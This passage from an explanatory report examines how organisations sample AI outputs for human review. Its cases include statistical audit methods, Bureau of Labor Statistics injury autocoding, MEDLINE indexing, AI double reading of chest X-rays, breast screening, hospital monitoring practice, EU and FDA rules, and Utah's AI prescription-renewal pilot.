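The method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points. With random selection, the same statistical method needed 814 checks and an older anytime-valid method needed 4,021. Better statistics therefore accounted for more of the reduction than the choice of cases did. On three public datasets, choosing the cases reduced the number of checks by between 4% and 19%.

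*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a similar approach with AI judges. People first check cases at a constant rate, and the results guide which cases they check later.

Zhou and colleagues instead test whether the model has a serious weakness, which they define as a group that makes up at least 5% of cases and on which accuracy falls below a target. The betting method limits false alarms even though the auditor can choose any case at any time and follow up suspicious results. In a simulation with a planted weakness, an auditor who knew where to look could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 checks.

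Another test used a language model that extracts social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a target of 83%, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each case's category.

Zhou and colleagues stress that such an audit cannot estimate average performance, because its purpose is to find hard cases. Passing the audit may also mean little, since less flexible auditors in their simulations often passed models with a planted weakness.

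### Sampling the cases a system acts on

Even a random sample of predictions can fail to show how often a model is wrong on the predictions people act on. Ma and Zhao studied models that predict how well candidate designs will perform, so that a laboratory can test only the most promising one. They trained two models the same way to predict how well a classifier would work with different settings. In a random sample of predictions, the first model was too optimistic 24.7% of the time and the second 25.2%. They then repeatedly used each model to choose the best of 1,000 candidates. The first model never overrated its choice by more than the allowed margin, while the second always did.

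The random audit could not distinguish the models because it measured how many predictions were too high, not which ones. The system acts only on the highest prediction, so an overestimate does no harm unless it moves a bad candidate to the top. In the worst case, if a model overrates 1% of candidates, the system will choose an overrated one 63% of the time when it picks from 100.

Ma and Zhao recommend an audit that imitates the real task. The auditor draws a set of candidates, lets the model choose one, checks only that one, and repeats. By the rule of three, about 300 rounds without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%.

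Many organisations act on some of a model's predictions without review and send others to a person. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 chest X-rays and reports 6,000 as normal without review, and a radiologist reads the other 4,000. If the hospital audits a sample of 300 from all 10,000, about 120 will be X-rays that a radiologist reads anyway. If the other 180 reports are all correct, they put an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate of the unreviewed reports. Drawing all 300 from the unreviewed reports would lower that bound to 1% for the same work.

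## What happens when organisations do this in practice?

Most of the evidence on choosing cases for review comes from simulations and stored data, but some organisations do it in their daily work, and a few have published their selection rules. Three of the four systems in the table are in use. The Dutch hospitals tried theirs on past X-rays.

| System | What people check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
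| Injury coding, US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Codes the model is unsure of | 19% of codes (2023) |
| Article indexing, US National Library of Medicine | Articles on important topics | About a third |
| Chest X-ray reports, two Dutch hospitals | Reports that disagree with an AI reading | 21% |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Everything at first, then a sample | 100%, later 5–10% |

### Coding injury reports

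The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses every year (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). Each one needs standard codes for the person's occupation, the type of injury, the part of the body, the event, and the object or substance that caused the harm. Before 2014, people assigned all of these codes. According to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, a model now picks the most likely code, and the bureau uses it if the model's confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise a person assigns the code.

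To set the threshold, the bureau had a panel of experts recode 1,000 cases. According to Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the bureau then combined the model's codes above each threshold from 0 to 100% with the original human codes below it, and compared each mixture with the experts' codes to find the most accurate one. Like CoDoC, the deferral system tested on mammograms, this method takes into account how well people do on the cases that are hard for the model. It doesn't account for the time they spend, so a person gets the case even if people are only slightly more accurate.

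The model did better than the human process on all five types of code, although regional and national reviewers had already checked the human codes.

| Type of code | Model matched experts | Human process matched experts |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Type of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% |
| Source of harm | 65.8% | 62.7% |

Some of the mismatches are probably differences of opinion. Oh reports that two experts who code the same description agree only about 70% of the time.

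The bureau automated the work gradually, starting with occupation codes. The next table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The last column is a simple average over six types of code, because the bureau counts secondary sources of harm separately.

| Survey year | Occupation codes assigned by the model | All six types |
|---|---|---|
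| 2014 | 26% | 4% |
| 2017 | 77% | 51% |
| 2019 | 90% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 81% |

The fall in 2020 was deliberate. The bureau had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", regardless of the model's confidence. This was a sensible precaution because the model's training data contained no such cases. The bureau later added COVID-19 cases to that data and went back to coding them automatically.

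The fall in 2023, the latest year with published figures, had a different cause. The bureau adopted a new classification of injuries and had to convert its old training data, but some codes had no exact equivalent. The automated share of injury-type codes dropped from 95% to 72%, while the share of occupation codes, which follow a separate classification, rose. Overall, the automated share fell from 92% to 81%, so people assigned 19% of the codes instead of 8%. With six codes for each of 200,000 cases, that is about 228,000 codes a year instead of 96,000.

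In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said that automation had freed staff for other important work. The bureau's tables show how much of the coding the model does, but not how often the codes it assigns with high confidence are wrong. Measure recommends in slides that a sample of cases be held back to reassess the model continually, which is the right way to find that error rate. Publishing the results would let outsiders estimate the residual risk.

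The bureau launched a similar system in 2024 for household spending diaries, which produce about 30,000 records a month, according to an abstract for the ISI World Statistics Congress. The US Census Bureau codes over two million descriptions of people's jobs and industries each year, and until 2012 its coders reviewed all of them, according to slides published by the National Academies.

Case-by-case review can overlook errors that are visible in the totals. The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* warns that a planned change in coding procedures put too many people in one catch-all occupation in the 2024 figures. It isn't clear that an automatic coder was responsible. Each person's code might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that record.

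### Indexing medical articles

The National Library of Medicine attaches subject terms to articles in MEDLINE, its database of medical research, so people can search by topic. In 2024 it introduced a neural network called MTIX, which uses an article's title, abstract, journal and dates to choose the terms.

The National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024) compares the network with human indexing on about 40,000 articles. MTIX had an F1 score of 74%, and the rule-based system it replaced had 58%. F1 combines the share of assigned terms that are right with the share of right terms that the system assigns. The test articles came from 2017 to 2022, years that the training data also covered, so the score is weak evidence of how well MTIX handles new topics.

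People also check about a third of the automatically indexed articles. The library chooses these mainly for their importance to users. For example, curators look at clinical trials, systematic reviews, and articles about genes or proteins, which are among the most frequent search topics.

The break-even rule partly supports this policy, because an error that affects more searches does more harm. But the likelihood of an error matters too, and publication types such as "clinical trial" are among the terms MTIX assigns best, with an F1 score of 88%. Curators may therefore spend some of their time checking terms that are usually right already. If errors are just as common in the other two thirds of articles, choosing by topic catches no more of them than choosing a third at random would.

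*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 publications and concludes that MTIX does not yet fully match human indexing. According to the review, about a third of records still need a person to correct mistakes and add missed concepts. The library sends the same share to curators, so the figure may reflect its policy rather than a measured need. Much of the research reviewed predates MTIX.

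A 2025 study in the review concluded that algorithmic indexing often overlooks important concepts. Users have difficulty reporting these omissions because they can see an irrelevant article in their search results, but not a relevant one that is missing because it lacks the right term. The user feedback that the library uses to improve MTIX will therefore tend to include too few of these errors.

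### Software that checks radiologists

An AI can also check people's work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. One part of the software looked for abnormalities in the image, and another extracted the findings from the radiologist's written report. The software flagged a case if the image seemed to show something important that the report didn't mention.

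It flagged 5,289 cases, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed them and picked out 47 that seemed to contain a missed finding important enough to affect the patient's care. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35 and rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding wasn't clearly there. Of the 35 confirmed findings, 25 were lung nodules (small spots that can be cancer), six were collapsed lungs and four were areas of consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung.

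Only one flag in 151 therefore led to a confirmed finding. But most of the flags were obviously wrong, so the company's radiologist spent about 3 seconds on each case and finished the queue in under five hours, or about 7.5 minutes per confirmed finding. If a radiologist's time costs $200 an hour, an assumed figure, the review cost about $25 per finding, not counting the software or the hospitals' second look. At $5 a check, the price in the earlier examples, it would have cost about $756 per finding.

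Some of the false alarms came from vague wording in the reports. A phrase such as "known extensive disease" can cover several findings without naming them, and the software may then treat each one as missed. In a random sample of 10% of the flagged cases, 18% of the reports contained such wording.

Nobody knows how many important findings the whole process missed. No one reviewed the 19,815 unflagged X-rays or rechecked the 5,242 flags dismissed by the company's radiologist, who couldn't see the patients' earlier images. Topff and colleagues cite research in which radiologists disagreed with each other on 1% to 3% of ordinary cases, which would be roughly 250 to 750 of these X-rays. Many such disagreements wouldn't matter to the patient, but the process confirmed only 35 findings, so it could have missed many others.

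Topff and colleagues describe a study by Cavallo and colleagues in which a narrower tool needed far fewer reviews. The software looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans.

| | Dutch chest X-rays | Emergency CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 25,104 | 19,246 |
| Flagged | 5,289 (21.1%) | 50 (0.3%) |
| Findings confirmed or reports amended | 35 | 34 |
| Flags per finding or amendment | 151 | 1.5 |
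| Findings or amendments per 1,000 cases | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The two tools found similar numbers of problems per scan, but CT scans show nodules more clearly than X-rays, and the Dutch software also looked for several other conditions. Still, a hospital that mainly wants to catch one kind of missed finding may do better with a tool that looks only for that and sends fewer cases for review.

### Breast screening in live use

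The Dutch X-rays dated from 2018 and from 2021–22, so the test came too late to affect the original reports. Germany's breast screening programme has used a similar safety net on current patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the study, called PRAIM, which involved 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI labelled mammograms as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high, and left the rest unlabelled. The suspicious label served as the safety net. The vendor monitored the AI's predictions throughout the study.

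The study included 463,094 women, 260,739 of whom had mammograms read with AI support. According to a review, *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the comparison group, and fewer recalls for further tests. The study was not a randomised trial, and the 17.6% increase combines the effect of the safety net with the effects of everything else the AI changed, including how radiologists handled the mammograms it classified as normal.

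Even a well-tested threshold may need adjusting when a system is deployed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that researchers tested on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's health service. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. Without this trial, a hospital could have sent far too many or too few cases to its radiologists.

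### How hospitals monitor the AI they buy

These projects had far more support than most hospitals can give. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, the interview study in which ten of the 16 participants weren't monitoring their AI, gives several practical reasons, most commonly a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the monitoring unpaid, and another said the vendor had offered no advice on it and no way to send feedback.

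Some hospitals put a button on the screen so that radiologists can agree or disagree with the AI. One participant pointed out that people tend to click when the AI is wrong but not when it is right. Suppose the AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 40 wrong. If radiologists click for half of the errors and 5% of the correct readings, they record 20 errors and 48 correct readings. The error rate among the recorded readings is 29%, compared with 4% across all 1,000 scans.

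A radiologist in the US used a more systematic method, in which software extracts the diagnosis from each written report, compares it with the AI's result and lists the disagreements for human review. The list can reveal errors by either the radiologist or the AI. This method is similar to the Dutch system. Nobody in the study described anything like Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model, which doesn't need a report for comparison.

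The interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the participants were already interested in AI, so the results don't show how common monitoring is now. A larger survey from 2022 was also discouraging, as 58.4% of its 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

### What the rules require

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard its output. The Act doesn't generally say what share of outputs they should check, but when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two people must normally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

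These duties don't apply yet because amendments in force since July 2026 have postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the duties start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems in the first group that are already on the market by their deadline are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

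In the United States, the most relevant FDA document is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives manufacturers non-binding recommendations. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, these include how a company should describe its plans for monitoring a device after sale. The draft does not set a share of predictions for human review either. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising the draft a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them.

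Another FDA policy could make monitoring harder for hospitals. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan to update its AI and then make those updates without a new application. The plan has to specify how the manufacturer will test the changes and tell users about them (Ballard Spahr, 2025). But after each update, a hospital would need to recheck any threshold or monitor it had tuned to the old version.

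Neither set of rules has anything like the US requirement for laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of negative Pap smears.

### Utah's review shares for AI prescriptions

Utah has set the shares of cases to be reviewed for one AI system. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI checks the patient's identity and current prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

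The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides review into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

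In every phase, the AI must also pass to a doctor any case that falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor too. The third phase therefore combines review of a fixed share of cases with targeted review.

The rule of three gives a likely upper limit on the error rate after each phase, assuming one renewal per patient and doctors who notice every error. If the first 250 renewals contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 1.2%. If the next 1,000 contain none either, the second phase alone would put the limit at 0.3%. If the AI then handles 1,000 renewals a month, doctors will check 50 to 100 of them, and a month without errors will show only that the rate is probably below 6% or 3%. A year of error-free checks would lower the limit to between 0.5% and 0.25%, so a sudden problem could go unnoticed for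 some time.

The agreement takes the 5–10% sample from "all processed renewals". If that includes cases a doctor has already handled, part of the sample will be decisions the AI didn't make alone. One of the main measures of success is whether doctors agree with the AI, but doctors who see its decision first may accept it too easily.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. It described the later sampling as random.

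About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah had added pilots with three other companies, and two large health systems had signed on.
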